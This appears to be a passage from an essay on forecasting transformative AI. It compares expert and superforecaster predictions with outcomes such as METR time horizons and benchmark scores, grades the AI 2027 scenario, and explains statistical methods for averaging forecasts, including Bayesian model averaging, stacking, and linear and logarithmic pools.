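In August and September 2025, the panel forecast when AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous mathematics problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports median probabilities of 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040 among the 277 experts who answered. For 2040, a quarter of the experts gave 30% or less and another quarter gave 81% or more.

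A year later, on 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow, with a computer-checked proof. The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) reports that up to 10,000 AI agents worked on it for about 88 hours. OpenAI had assigned them all six open Millennium Prize problems. OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said, "We didn't expect it to solve any." Two mathematicians dispute the credit, but they had also used AI.

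The panel's numbers were much too low as forecasts of what AI could do. Judged that way, the odds shift by 2.7 to 1 toward the experts who gave 81% by 2040 and away from those who gave 30%. Their official scores will differ, because the question resolves only when the Clay Institute recognises a solution. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland, who also co-wrote the panel's report, says the Clay Institute waits at least two years after publication and requires general acceptance by mathematicians. The Clay Institute took seven years to award the only earlier prize.

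Mayland therefore gave 2% for 2027, 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. His 2027 answer will earn a nearly perfect Brier score of 0.0004. A forecaster who was certain AI would solve a problem in 2026 but ignored the rules and put 90% on 2027 will get 0.81.

The panel's written reasons show that this fine print affected their forecasts. Many of those who gave low probabilities cited the two-year rule, so their answers reveal little about what they expected of AI. Others thought that language models could recombine known techniques but could not produce the new ideas such problems need, and they were wrong. Those with high forecasts often relied on a remark by Google DeepMind's chief executive in January 2025 that his company was close to solving one of the problems, which the press later identified as Navier–Stokes. A different company solved that problem.

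The wider crowd was also cautious. In November 2025, the 230 Metaculus users forecasting on *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (isinlor, 2020) gave AI a 38% chance of producing the next solution before human mathematicians.

#### Time horizons

Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the panel forecast the longest 80% time horizon that METR would measure by the end of the year. The record at the start was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours from the experts, 3.5 from the superforecasters and 3 from the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

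Growth from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in a little over eight months implies a doubling time of seven months, which is METR's original estimate of the long-run trend. The experts had therefore in effect assumed that the faster growth of the previous two years would not last. A four-month doubling time would have given 6.4 hours.

In November, Kinniment and colleagues updated METR's series and reported a 40-hour horizon, presumably at 50% reliability. If the horizon at 80% reliability is a fifth as long, it is about eight hours, more than twice the panel's forecast. The median expert had not expected it to reach eight hours until 2030.

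People who follow this measure closely were also too cautious. In January, Cotra forecast a 50% horizon of 24 hours by the end of 2026, with an 80% chance it would be below about 40. She had started from the long-run trend, which gave slightly under 20 hours, and raised it a little. In March she decided her forecast was far too low and guessed more than 100 hours. The latest figures fall between her two forecasts. If the horizon was 40 hours in late November and doubles every 3.6 months, it will be about 50 hours at the end of the year.

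A forecast of time horizons is also partly a forecast of how METR will measure them. When METR (2026) changed its set of tasks in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, equivalent to more than two months of progress at the current pace. In May, METR warned on its time horizons page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had.

#### A coding benchmark

The panel's largest miss came in December 2025. The median expert expected the best AI to solve 14% of the problems on the hard part of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, five years earlier than the median forecast. The test's small size explains part of the surprise. One reader pointed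 out that the hard set had only 15 problems, so 33% meant solving five, and earlier models had already solved three between them.

These examples all suggest that forecasters expect AI to progress too slowly, but that is partly a result of when people look. A question about whether something will happen by 2040 can resolve yes early, but it can't resolve no until 2040. Similarly, the longest time horizon so far can only rise during the year. If people count only the questions that events have already overtaken, forecasters will seem to have underestimated AI even if their forecasts are good on average. A fairer test would take questions that share a deadline and count all of them.

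### The 2025 survey

The AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, ran such a survey for 2025, and Epoch AI analysed the answers of its 421 participants. Most had some professional or academic experience of AI, though usually no more than five years. Their median date for HLMI was 2030, which is unusually early, and 90% expected it by 2040. The table gives their median forecasts for the end of 2025.

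| Measure | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer-security competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
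| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

Epoch AI concludes that the benchmark forecasts were mostly accurate. This is a little less impressive than it looks, because OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open. o3 raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%, more than half of the year's gain, and the SWE-bench score from 55% to 71.7%. About two thirds of participants answered after the announcement, according to figures from the AI Futures Project, which helped run the survey.

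Participants did much worse on revenue, which was nearly twice their forecast. The organisers had given them an out-of-date starting figure, but this explains only part of the error. Many participants reasoned that revenue would double or triple, but it grew almost fivefold from the correct starting figure of about $6.4 billion. They also overestimated how much public concern would rise, as it barely moved.

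The survey's participants also gave probabilities that OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were: 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The Brier scores are 0.16, 0.12 and 0.49, an average of 0.26, which is slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. Three questions are too few to judge anyone's skill, but the result fits the broader pattern. The participants could extrapolate a benchmark with a published history, and had more trouble with consequences that nobody had measured for long. The survey therefore supports extrapolating benchmark scores over short periods much more than it supports extrapolating from those scores to effects on society.

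Forecasters associated with short timelines did fairly well. Cotra came third out of 413, and three named staff of the AI Futures Project finished 10th, 16th and 41st. Their colleague Eli Lifland kept his own name off the leaderboard because he resolved the questions and decided how to score them.

### Grading *AI 2027*

The AI Futures Project has also graded its own scenario, *AI 2027*. The scenario describes a single course of events without probabilities, so it can't have a Brier or logarithmic score. Lifland and Kokotajlo instead compared its pace with that of real progress, which they found in February 2026 to be 65% as fast. In a note added in July, after more data had come in, they raised the figure to about 75%.

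The average combines predictions that varied widely in accuracy. *AI 2027* predicted that OpenAI's revenue would reach $18 billion, and it reached about $20 billion. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than predicted. *AI 2027* also predicted that the best SWE-bench score would rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but it rose to 74.5%, an increase of less than a fifth of what was predicted.

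Grading choices can affect a scenario's score as much as the data. Lifland and Kokotajlo grouped the predictions into categories before averaging, which gave paces between 58% and 66%, depending on how they averaged. Counting each prediction separately gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but they considered that a worse indicator. The time-horizon curve they originally published contained an error. Progress was at 66% of that curve's pace and 104% of the pace of the curve they had meant to publish.

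Averaging the same results in different ways changes the projected dates. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, has AI advancing from full automation of coding to superintelligence during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo calculate that at 65% of the scenario's pace, this advance would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. By the same arithmetic, it would start in spring 2028 at 58% and in May 2027 at 84%, a difference of about eleven months. Lifland and Kokotajlo also expect growth in computing power and staff to slow, which delays their own adjusted estimate to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

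They judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on pace, but those are easier to pass. For example, the scenario had AI agents in 2025 being impressive in theory and unreliable in practice, which was unlikely to turn out clearly false. They deserve credit for publishing specific numbers and a spreadsheet of the results, which lets other people redo the grading. The graded predictions combined trend extrapolation and judgement, and they covered a period when AI had not yet had much chance to speed up its own development. The grades are therefore little evidence about the feedback loop that produces the scenario's early dates. The first strong evidence on that loop, METR's November estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic, came after both grades.

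### From short-run accuracy to long-run dates

Forecasters would like to know whether the people with the best records expect TAI sooner or later than everyone else. The Forecasting Research Institute looked for a similar link in the 2022 tournament, between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and how likely they thought various catastrophes were by 2100. The correlations were close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

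This result doesn't prove that no link exists. With 169 people, chance can easily produce correlations of up to about 0.15, so a modest real link could go unnoticed. Thirty-eight questions, many of them related, also measure skill imprecisely, which makes any true correlation look smaller. And the Institute compared accuracy with beliefs about risk, not beliefs about arrival dates.

In the 2025 survey, Epoch AI found that people who expected HLMI by 2030 scored slightly worse than those who expected it later, but the difference was not statistically significant. Nine in ten participants expected HLMI by 2040, so the survey mostly compares people with short timelines to people with somewhat longer ones. It includes almost nobody who expects HLMI in the 2070s.

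Even with a larger sample, two people could agree about every benchmark and still disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive. Epoch AI gives the example of Lifland, whose median for AGI was around 2031, and Ege Erdil, who has argued publicly for timelines of several decades. Much of their disagreement is about whether high benchmark scores mean that AI is close to replacing workers. The AI Futures Project writes that accurate benchmark forecasts would "naively" suggest that HLMI is on track for 2030. The qualifier is needed because the participants' date for HLMI also depends on that disputed step, which the accuracy of their benchmark forecasts doesn't test.

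Questions with longer horizons will help show which group forecasts more accurately. The tournament's next batch resolves in 2030 and includes whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%, so a yes would favour the experts by nine to one, but a no would favour the superforecasters by less than 1.1 to one.

Economic models have almost no track record because they predict little that would happen before TAI. Economists' forecasts of American growth in 2025–29 can't resolve until the period ends, and one recession could hide the small effect they expect from rapid AI progress. The closest test so far is the 2025 revenue question, on which even enthusiasts guessed too low. It is a weak test of economic models, because the respondents were mostly young AI professionals rather than economists, and AI companies'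 revenue of $30 billion is about a thousandth of the American economy.

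## What are the ways of averaging forecasts, and what does each assume?

Track records don't show that any one method is best at forecasting TAI, so a forecaster may prefer to average several. The forecaster then has to choose a weight for each forecast and a formula for combining them. Epoch AI's average of published timelines was sensitive to both choices. Statisticians have rules for making these choices, and each rule works well only if the forecasts relate to the truth in a particular way.

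### Is the true model on the list?

How to set the weights depends on whether one of the models is true. Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2018), in *Using Stacking to Average Bayesian Predictive Distributions*, separate three cases:

- **M-closed:** the true model is on the list, but nobody knows which one it is.
- **M-complete:** the true model exists but is not on the list. The forecaster uses simpler models because they are easier to compute or explain.
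- **M-open:** the forecaster knows that no model on the list is true and can't write down the true one, because it is too difficult or because time or expertise is lacking.

TAI forecasting is an M-open problem, whereas deciding whether a die is fair or loaded in one known way is M-closed. Nobody believes that TAI will arrive exactly when effective compute passes a threshold based on the human brain, or that time horizons will double at a fixed pace until AI is good enough. The people who built these models know the models leave out wars, regulation and future discoveries. Writing down the true model would take a theory of how intelligence depends on computation, data and ideas, which nobody has.

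In a comment published with Yao and colleagues' paper, Robert Winkler and three co-authors go further, doubting that most real problems have a true model at all. They would treat each model as a source of useful information.

Yao and colleagues would ideally build one larger model that includes the competing models as special cases. Davidson did something like this for compute models, since his model roughly reduces to Cotra's when the feedback from AI to research is switched off. But nobody knows how to build a single model that includes a survey of researchers, a trend in time horizons and a count of past years without transformative AI, so forecasters average the forecasts instead.

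### Bayesian model averaging

Bayesian model averaging (BMA) weights each model by the probability that it is the true one, given the data y:

P(M_k | y) = p(y | M_k) × P(M_k) ÷ Σ_j [p(y | M_j) × P(M_j)]

P(M_k) is the probability that the forecaster gave model k before seeing the data. The term p(y | M_k), called the marginal likelihood, is the probability that the model gave to the data, averaged over the values that its unknown parameters θ might take:

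p(y | M_k) = ∫ p(y | θ, M_k) × p(θ | M_k) dθ

The combined probability of TAI by year t is the weighted sum of the models' probabilities:

F(t) = Σ_k P(M_k | y) × F_k(t)

In the M-closed case, with sound priors, BMA gives the best forecasts on average. But the marginal likelihood depends on the prior for θ, even when the forecasts hardly do. Yao and colleagues give the example of a parameter whose estimate probably lies between −1 and 1. A prior centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 10 is already so wide that it has almost no effect on the fitted model. Raising the standard deviation to 100 or 1,000 therefore barely changes the predictions, but it divides the model's posterior probability by about 10 or 100, because the prior spreads its probability over many more values that fit the data badly.

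The same thing could happen to two people who extrapolate the same series of time horizons. If one starts with a much vaguer prior for the doubling time, the two will still give nearly the same date after a few years of data, but one could get ten times the weight of the other. Modellers choose many of their priors by judgement, so these weights would partly reflect how vague a prior each modeller chose.

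When no model is true, BMA's weight on the model whose distribution is closest to the truth goes to 100% as data accumulate. The forecaster ends up relying entirely on a model known to be false.

Yao and colleagues demonstrate this with a simulation. They drew data from a normal distribution with a mean of 3.4 and a standard deviation of 1. The eight candidate models were also normal with a standard deviation of 1, but their means were the whole numbers from 1 to 8, so all of them were wrong. The closest was centred on 3. Each new observation typically multiplies the odds favouring it over the model centred on 4 by about 1.1. After 200 observations the odds are hundreds of millions to one, although a mixture of the two would describe the data better than either.

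### Stacking

Yao and colleagues recommend stacking, which chooses the weights whose mixture best predicts data held back from the models. Using the logarithmic score, the weights are those that maximise

(1/n) Σ_i log [ Σ_k w_k × p(y_i | y_−i, M_k) ]

where no weight is negative, the weights add up to one, and y_−i means all the data except observation i. In practice, the forecaster leaves out one observation, fits every model to the rest, and records the probability that each model gives to the missing one. After doing this for every observation, the forecaster looks for the weights that give the mixture the best average score.

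Bayesian model averaging scores each model separately, while stacking scores the combined forecast. Under stacking, a model with a worse overall record can therefore keep a large weight if it does well where the others fail.

In the simulation, stacking kept a combination of models no matter how much data there was. Averaged over 500 runs, its forecasts of new data scored better than BMA's except with very few observations. The stacked forecast was still not exact, because a mixture of curves centred on 3 and 4 is slightly wider than the true curve.

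Yao and colleagues then fixed the number of observations at 15 and added more and more copies of the model centred on 4. Each copy had its own prior weight, so BMA shifted towards 4 and its forecasts got worse. The stacked forecast hardly changed, because a copy adds nothing new to the mixture. This is useful for TAI forecasting, where some models have several close variants and others have none.

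Stacking can't correct for an error that every model on the list makes in the same direction. In another published comment, Merlise Clyde keeps the eight candidates but moves the true mean to 42. BMA settles on the model centred on 8, and stacking does no better. Similarly, no weighted average of the experts' and superforecasters' forecasts in the 2022 tournament could have given AI more than an 8.6% chance of reaching the gold standard at the Mathematical Olympiad, which was the experts' figure.

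### One record, two sets of weights

Suppose four questions have resolved. The table below shows the probability that each of two timeline models gave to the actual outcomes. The last column shows the same for the mixture that stacking chooses.

| Question | Model A | Model B | 63% A, 37% B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.43 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.36 |
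| Product | 0.012 | 0.009 | 0.017 |

With equal priors, BMA gives A a weight of 0.012 ÷ (0.012 + 0.009) = 57%. For stacking, the forecaster finds the weight w on A that maximises

log(0.2 + 0.4w) + log(0.3 + 0.2w) + log(0.5 − 0.4w) + log(0.3 + 0.1w)

which is about 0.63. The models were fixed before the questions resolved, so there is no need to refit them.

The two rules nearly agree after four questions. But if the same pattern repeats ten times, A's advantage of 4 to 3 becomes (4/3)^10, or about 18 to 1, and BMA gives A 95%. Stacking still gives it 63%, because the average score of every possible mixture is unchanged.

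Which weights are better depends on whether A or B could be true. If one of them is true, forty questions are good evidence that it is A. If neither is true, A will probably keep doing badly on questions like the third, and B will still be useful for those. Over another forty questions with the same pattern, a mixture fixed at 63% would assign the outcomes about 12 times as much probability as one fixed at 95%.

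The BMA calculation also multiplies the probabilities together, which is correct only if each model treats the questions as independent. If the questions share a cause, as the AI questions in the 2022 tournament did, the evidence for A is much weaker than 18 to 1.

Stacking can be unstable when there are few data. Without the third question, A beats B every time, and stacking gives A 100% of the weight, while BMA gives it 87%. Yao and colleagues found that their approximation was poor when a model had fewer than five observations per parameter. Peter Grünwald and Rianne de Heide, who also commented on the paper, tested stacking on 50 data points and 30 regression models and found that it overfitted, though less badly than BMA.

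### Weights without an arrival

Both rules have to take their weights from intermediate quantities, such as growth in effective compute, time horizons and how much AI speeds up research, because TAI hasn't arrived yet.

Both rules need every model to give probabilities for the same data, but timeline models forecast different things. Cotra's model implies a growth rate for effective compute but no time horizon. GATE forecasts investment and output. The semi-informative priors model forecasts only whether each year's attempt succeeds. All of them imply a probability that TAI would not have arrived by now, but these probabilities do little to distinguish the models.

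Weighting models by how well they predict an intermediate quantity may also favour a model that is wrong over the long run. Suppose that in one model, time horizons double every four months forever, and in another they start at the same pace but level off at 100 times today's level. After a year, the models predict increases of 8x and 7.5x, a difference that measurement error in time horizons would hide. After three years, the predictions are 512x and 84x, and the gap keeps growing. A forecaster with a year of data would give the models nearly equal weights and have almost no basis for deciding which to trust in the 2040s.

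Yao and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their reply to the comments. Stacking assumes the future will resemble the past, and a model that predicts well in the short term may do badly in the long run. TAI would be a large break with the past, so the assumption is least likely to hold where the forecaster most needs it. BMA doesn't avoid the problem. Kenichiro McAlinn, Knut Are Aastveit and Mike West, who forecast economic time series, report that it often settles quickly on the wrong model and then fails to adapt when the data change.

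#### Scoring on future data

The usual version of stacking is too lenient a test for time series models, because a model can predict 2023 after seeing the data for 2024. Philip Dawid, another of the commentators, would have each model predict the next observation from earlier ones only, and score those forecasts. Yao and colleagues accept this approach for time series and add that the models can also forecast several steps ahead. A forecaster interested in the next five years could fit the models to data up to 2020 and score their forecasts for 2025.

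Forecasts over longer horizons can be tested less often. The five years after Cotra's 2020 report provide five tests of one-year growth in effective compute, one of five-year growth, and none of twenty-year growth.

#### Letting the weights vary

A forecaster could also let the weights differ between short-range and long-range forecasts, using the method in *Bayesian hierarchical stacking* (Yao, Pirš and colleagues, 2021). Stacking each group of observations separately would overfit. With only one observation per group, all the weight would go to whichever model did best on it. The method instead assumes that each group's weights vary around a shared average, and it estimates the size of the variation from the data. Groups with many observations largely keep their own weights, and groups with few get weights close to the average. In a version for time series, recent observations can count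 for more, and the weights can change over time.

For timelines, the groups could be forecasts one, two and five years ahead. The group that matters most, twenty years ahead, has no observations, so its weights would come almost entirely from the short-range groups. The method could still be useful. If trend extrapolation steadily lost weight as the horizon lengthened, for example, that would be a reason to give it less weight at twenty years, but the forecaster would have to judge how much less.

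### Linear and logarithmic pools

BMA and stacking use different weights but the same formula, a weighted average of probabilities, which statisticians call a linear pool. In a logarithmic pool, the forecaster raises each probability to the power of its weight, multiplies the results, and rescales them so that they add up to one:

linear pool: p(t) = Σ_k w_k × p_k(t)

logarithmic pool: p(t) = c × Π_k p_k(t)^(w_k)

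Here p_k(t) is the probability that forecast k gives to arrival at date t, and c is the rescaling factor. For a yes-or-no question, the logarithmic pool is the same as averaging the log odds. In an example from *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022), one expert gives an event a probability of 0.1% and another gives it 50%. The logarithmic pool gives about 3%, while the linear pool gives 25%.

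The difference can be much larger for arrival dates. Suppose one method gives 2028 ± 2 years and another gives 2045 ± 5, both as normal curves with equal weights. (A real forecast would give no probability to dates that have already passed.) Winkler and his co-authors suggest a third formula, which averages the dates at which the forecasts reach each probability. In the simulation with a true mean of 3.4, this formula could recover the true curve exactly, which no mixture can do.

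| Formula | Median | Chance of arrival by 2035 | Chance of arrival after 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 2032.9 | 51% | 42% |
| Logarithmic pool | 2030.3 | 96% | 0.01% |
| Average of the dates | 2036.5 | 33% | 16% |

The linear pool has two peaks, near 2028 and 2045. Its median falls between them, in a period that both forecasters think unlikely. The logarithmic pool is a single normal curve, 2030.3 ± 2.6. Its centre is close to 2028 because each forecast counts in proportion to its weight divided by the square of its error, so the 2028 forecast counts 6.25 times as much as the other. The logarithmic pool gives almost no probability to dates after 2040, while the 2045 forecaster gave them 84%.

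Stated confidence therefore matters far more in a logarithmic pool than in a linear one. If the error on the 2028 forecast were five years instead of two, the linear pool's chance of arrival by 2035 would fall only from 51% to 47%, but the logarithmic pool's would fall from 96% to 38%. This is a serious drawback for TAI forecasting because modellers' stated errors are often too small. If both forecasts had an error of two years, the logarithmic pool would centre on the middle of 2036, also with an error of two years, even though that date is more than four standard deviations from either forecast.

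#### The case for multiplying

The best argument for the logarithmic pool is that people can have good reasons for very low probabilities. Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, imagines a monster under one of three beds. One expert looks under the first bed, finds nothing, and gives it a probability of 0.04%, splitting the rest equally between the other two. Another expert does the same after checking the second bed. The monster is almost certainly under the third bed, and the logarithmic pool gives that bed 94.6%. The linear pool gives it only 50%, the probability each expert gave it without knowing what the other had found.

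For a yes-or-no question, each expert's log odds equal the prior's log odds plus a term for the strength of the evidence that expert has seen, provided the experts start from the same prior. Averaging the log odds gives the view of someone who has seen evidence of average strength. If the experts' evidence is independent, the forecaster should add the evidence terms instead of averaging them, which moves the result further from the prior. The more the evidence overlaps, the smaller this adjustment should be. Neyman cites findings that logarithmic pooling typically does better than linear pooling on real forecasts.

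The logarithmic pool also has a mathematical advantage called external Bayesianity. If all the forecasters agree on what a new piece of evidence means, they get the same answer whether they update before or after pooling. *Composite Bayesian inference* (2015) reports a proof that, among formulas that combine forecasters' probabilities separately for each outcome, only logarithmic pools with weights adding up to one have this property.

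A linear pool with fixed weights can give different results depending on whether forecasters update on new evidence before or after pooling. Suppose that 2031 begins without TAI. If the forecasters in the example pool their forecasts and then update on this, the chance of arrival by 2035 is 8%, but if they update separately and then pool with equal weights, it is 51%.

But the 8% is the more sensible answer. The forecaster who expected 2028 gave only a 7% chance of reaching 2031 without TAI, and updating the pool reduces that forecast's weight to 6%. Pooling again with equal weights ignores that forecaster's miss. The logarithmic pool is consistent, giving about 90% in either order, but the failed forecast keeps all its influence. The example suggests that a forecaster who uses a linear pool should update its weights, as in BMA, and that external Bayesianity alone is a weak reason to multiply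 forecasts.

*LLM-Prior* (2025) adds that only logarithmic pooling guarantees a single-peaked result whenever the inputs belong to a common class of single-peaked curves, which includes the normal. A single peak is convenient for calculation, but two peaks may accurately represent what forecasters know when they disagree about whether some obstacle exists.

#### The case for averaging

The linear pool is exactly right when one forecast is correct, nobody knows which, and each forecast's weight is the probability that it is correct. *Average probabilities, not log odds* defends it on these grounds and because it keeps probabilities consistent with one another. In the example with normal curves, logarithmic pooling gives a 96% chance of arrival by 2035 when applied to the two full distributions, but 91% when applied only to the forecasters' answers to "will TAI arrive by 2035?" The logarithmic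 result depends on how finely the possible dates are divided, while the linear pool gives 51% both ways.

*Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) notes that no formula can have both this kind of consistency and external Bayesianity. It also reports that Dennis Lindley, Christian Genest and James Zidek doubted that either property was a good test, because a group's pooled distribution is not one person's belief and needn't behave like one.

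*Some Problems for Convex Bayesians* (2013) argues against the consistency argument. In its example, someone who suspects that many professors are eccentric asks two of them a serious question, and also asks for the probability that Richard Nixon was an extraterrestrial. A professor who gives this a positive probability loses all credibility on the serious question. Pooling only the serious answers with fixed weights ignores this information. Similarly, a forecaster should give less weight to a model that assigned a high probability to TAI before 2020, even when asking only about 2035.

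Multiplying also means that if any forecast with a positive weight gives an outcome zero probability, so does the logarithmic pool. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) calls this the veto effect. It can happen by accident. Grace and colleagues' fitted curves, for example, give zero probability to the event never happening, so a logarithmic pool that included them would too, even if every other forecaster thought "never" quite likely.

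The choice also affects planning. If one forecaster gives TAI a 20% chance by 2030 and another gives it 0.1%, the linear pool gives 10% and the logarithmic pool gives 1.6%. *Average probabilities, not log odds* argues that decision-makers should consider the chance that the higher estimate is right, and that a single unreliable source can move an average of log odds by any amount.

Readers of the essay pointed out that a linear pool is vulnerable to unreliable sources too. Suppose nine people think a lottery ticket has a 1 in 100 million chance of winning and one thinks it has a 1 in 10 chance. The average probability is about 1%, which would make the ticket an excellent buy. Averaging the log odds gives about 1 in 20 million. Averaging log odds also usually did better in another reader's simulation, where experts observe the same process at different times and the best informed tend to give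 the most extreme probabilities.

### Which formula suits timelines?

The logarithmic pool is defensible when each forecaster has separate evidence about the same question and states its strength accurately. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) prefers it when the experts' data sets are certain to be distinct. If the 2028 forecaster had solid evidence against late dates, and the 2045 forecaster had equally solid evidence against very early ones, a date in between would be reasonable. The linear pool is defensible when the forecasts follow from incompatible assumptions. For example, one forecaster may think a superhuman AI researcher would soon master every other field, while another thinks that would take decades of new data. They can't both be right, and a date in between may be wrong on either view.

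Forecasters of TAI mostly use linear pools. Cotra's mixture of anchors is one, since at most one of the compute requirements can be correct. Grace and colleagues averaged their respondents' curves, and the AI Futures Project mixes its three extrapolations. Multiplying distributions is more useful inside a model, where several measurements estimate the same quantity, such as the current speed-up from AI.

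Winkler and his co-authors object that a linear pool of well-calibrated forecasts is usually underconfident. That is a good reason to avoid linear pooling when the forecasters have proved reliable. But two well-calibrated forecasters would rarely produce ranges as far apart as 2028 ± 2 and 2045 ± 5 for the same event. Such a gap suggests that at least one is overconfident, in which case the pool's wider distribution is an advantage.

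A forecaster can often tell whether a disagreement comes from complementary evidence or rival assumptions by asking whether each side would change its date after seeing the other's evidence. If they would, it is better to share the evidence and forecast again than to pool the old answers by any formula. If they have already seen it and still disagree, as Sarma and colleagues report even of people who work together, they probably hold rival assumptions. The linear pool is therefore the safer choice for most of the disagreement about TAI.

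## How much is it worth when several methods agree?

Agreement between methods is a reason to trust a forecast date more only to the extent that the methods could have been wrong independently. If three models use the same wrong growth rate for effective compute, they can agree closely and all be wrong.

### The effective number of methods

Suppose K methods have errors of the same typical size σ, and the errors of any two have correlation ρ. The variance of their average is:

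σ² × (1 + (K − 1)ρ) ÷ K

If the errors were independent, the variance would be σ² ÷ K. The effective number of methods is how many independent methods would do as well as the K correlated ones:

effective number = K ÷ (1 + (K − 1)ρ)

Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, credit the formula to Kish (1965). Three methods correlated at 0.7 are worth 3 ÷ 2.4 = 1.25 independent methods. Ten are worth 1.37, and the total can never exceed 1 ÷ 0.7 = 1.43, however many are added.

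The correlation comes from errors that the methods share. Suppose each method's date is typically off by 12 months because of a shared input and by another 8 months for its own reasons. Then ρ is 12² ÷ (12² + 8²), or about 0.7. One method has a typical error of 14.4 months, and the average of three has a typical error of 12.9 months. If the methods' errors were independent, averaging would reduce it to 8.3 months. The three dates differ only because of the 8-month errors, so a forecaster who judges their accuracy by how closely they agree will miss the 12-month shared error.

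Shared errors are large in fields where researchers can measure them. Fortuna and Bertalanič collected 2.5 million answers from 15 language models to rough-estimation questions. Errors in answers from the same model were correlated at about 0.9, so thirty answers were equivalent to about 1.1 independent answers. Averaging thirty answers reduced the error by a median of 1.7%, whereas averaging thirty unbiased, independent answers would have reduced it by 74–79%. Letting the models see one another's answers and revise their own removed 93% of the disagreement within a team but left the shared error unchanged.

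Disease forecasters have the same problem. In *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025), an average of many models beat a simple baseline by 34%. In theory, it would have beaten the baseline by 97% if the models had been unbiased and their errors uncorrelated. One cluster of 14 models had an average correlation of 0.86, so together they provided about as much information as 1.15 independent models.

### Three anchors in one model

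The AI Futures Project's original model used time horizons to estimate how much effective compute AC would require. In August 2026 the group added two other anchors for that estimate, coding uplift and the leading AI company's revenue. It runs the model separately with each of the three anchors, keeping everything else the same, and each author chooses weights for mixing the results.

They gave uplift the most weight because it has the clearest threshold for AC of the three anchors and because it grows more like a steady exponential than time horizons do. According to a reader who quoted the AI Futures Project's website, Daniel Kokotajlo put 49.9% of his weight on uplift and the rest on time horizons and revenue. His median for AC using uplift alone was October 2027.

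Kokotajlo was struck that all three anchors "gave basically the same answer, independently". He had guessed the parameters without working out the dates they implied, and he took the agreement as some reason to be a little more confident. His final forecast was slightly narrower than the model's.

The anchors do use different data, and METR's tests, surveys of programmers and company sales can each be misleading for different reasons. Another reader trusted the revenue anchor least, because much of this year's revenue comes from trial projects and deals that suppliers finance. That would distort the revenue anchor without affecting METR's time horizons.

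But all three dates depend on the same forecast of effective compute. Suppose, for illustration, that the anchors put AC 1.2, 1.4 and 1.6 orders of magnitude away. If effective compute grows 10.7x a year, AC arrives 14, 16 or 19 months from now. If it grows 3.6x a year, AC arrives in 26, 30 or 35 months. The three dates are still fairly close together, but each is at least a year later.

Kokotajlo also set the parameters for all three, and the data allowed a wide range of values. Anthropic's revenue had grown tenfold a year for several years, but the authors expected a slowdown and used 5–7x, at which a tenfold rise takes 14 to 17 months instead of 12. For uplift, Kokotajlo chose a doubling time of five months when staff surveys suggested 3.5. Both choices are defensible, but someone who already expected AC around the end of 2027 could easily make a series of defensible choices that produced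 that date. The AI Futures Project concedes that its authors may have been "subconsciously biased to confirm our existing views", though they tried not to look at the results while choosing. Eli Lifland did look at the results of the simple uplift model before setting his uplift parameters.

Lifland and colleagues' final forecasts suggest how much these choices matter. Their medians for AC are November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Brendan Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland. These span 26 months, although all three people used the same model and set of anchors. Some of the gap comes from adjustments they made afterwards, since Lifland moved his dates later to allow for unknown mistakes in the model. But if one person's anchors agree closely while different people's forecasts disagree, the agreement probably comes largely from that person's choices.

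Kokotajlo also counted a fourth method. If progress continues at 75% of the pace in *AI 2027*, AC arrives in mid-2027, and at 60% it arrives in early 2028. This method adds little independent evidence, because Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated the pace partly from time horizons, uplift and revenue, and the group also wrote the scenario.

If the three anchors' errors correlate at 0.7, which is a guess, averaging them makes the typical error about 11% smaller, compared with 42% if the errors were independent. Kokotajlo's small increase in confidence was therefore about right, even though "independently" was too strong. Halstead instead cut the model's 70% chance of AC by January 2030 to 60%, because the model seemed overconfident. His reason was better, since within three months METR estimated a speed-up at Anthropic that the model had not predicted. All three anchors depended on the model,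 so their agreement gave no warning of this.

### Six methods and one company

For their November update, Lifland and colleagues used more methods, this time to date SAR.

| Method | Date for SAR | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
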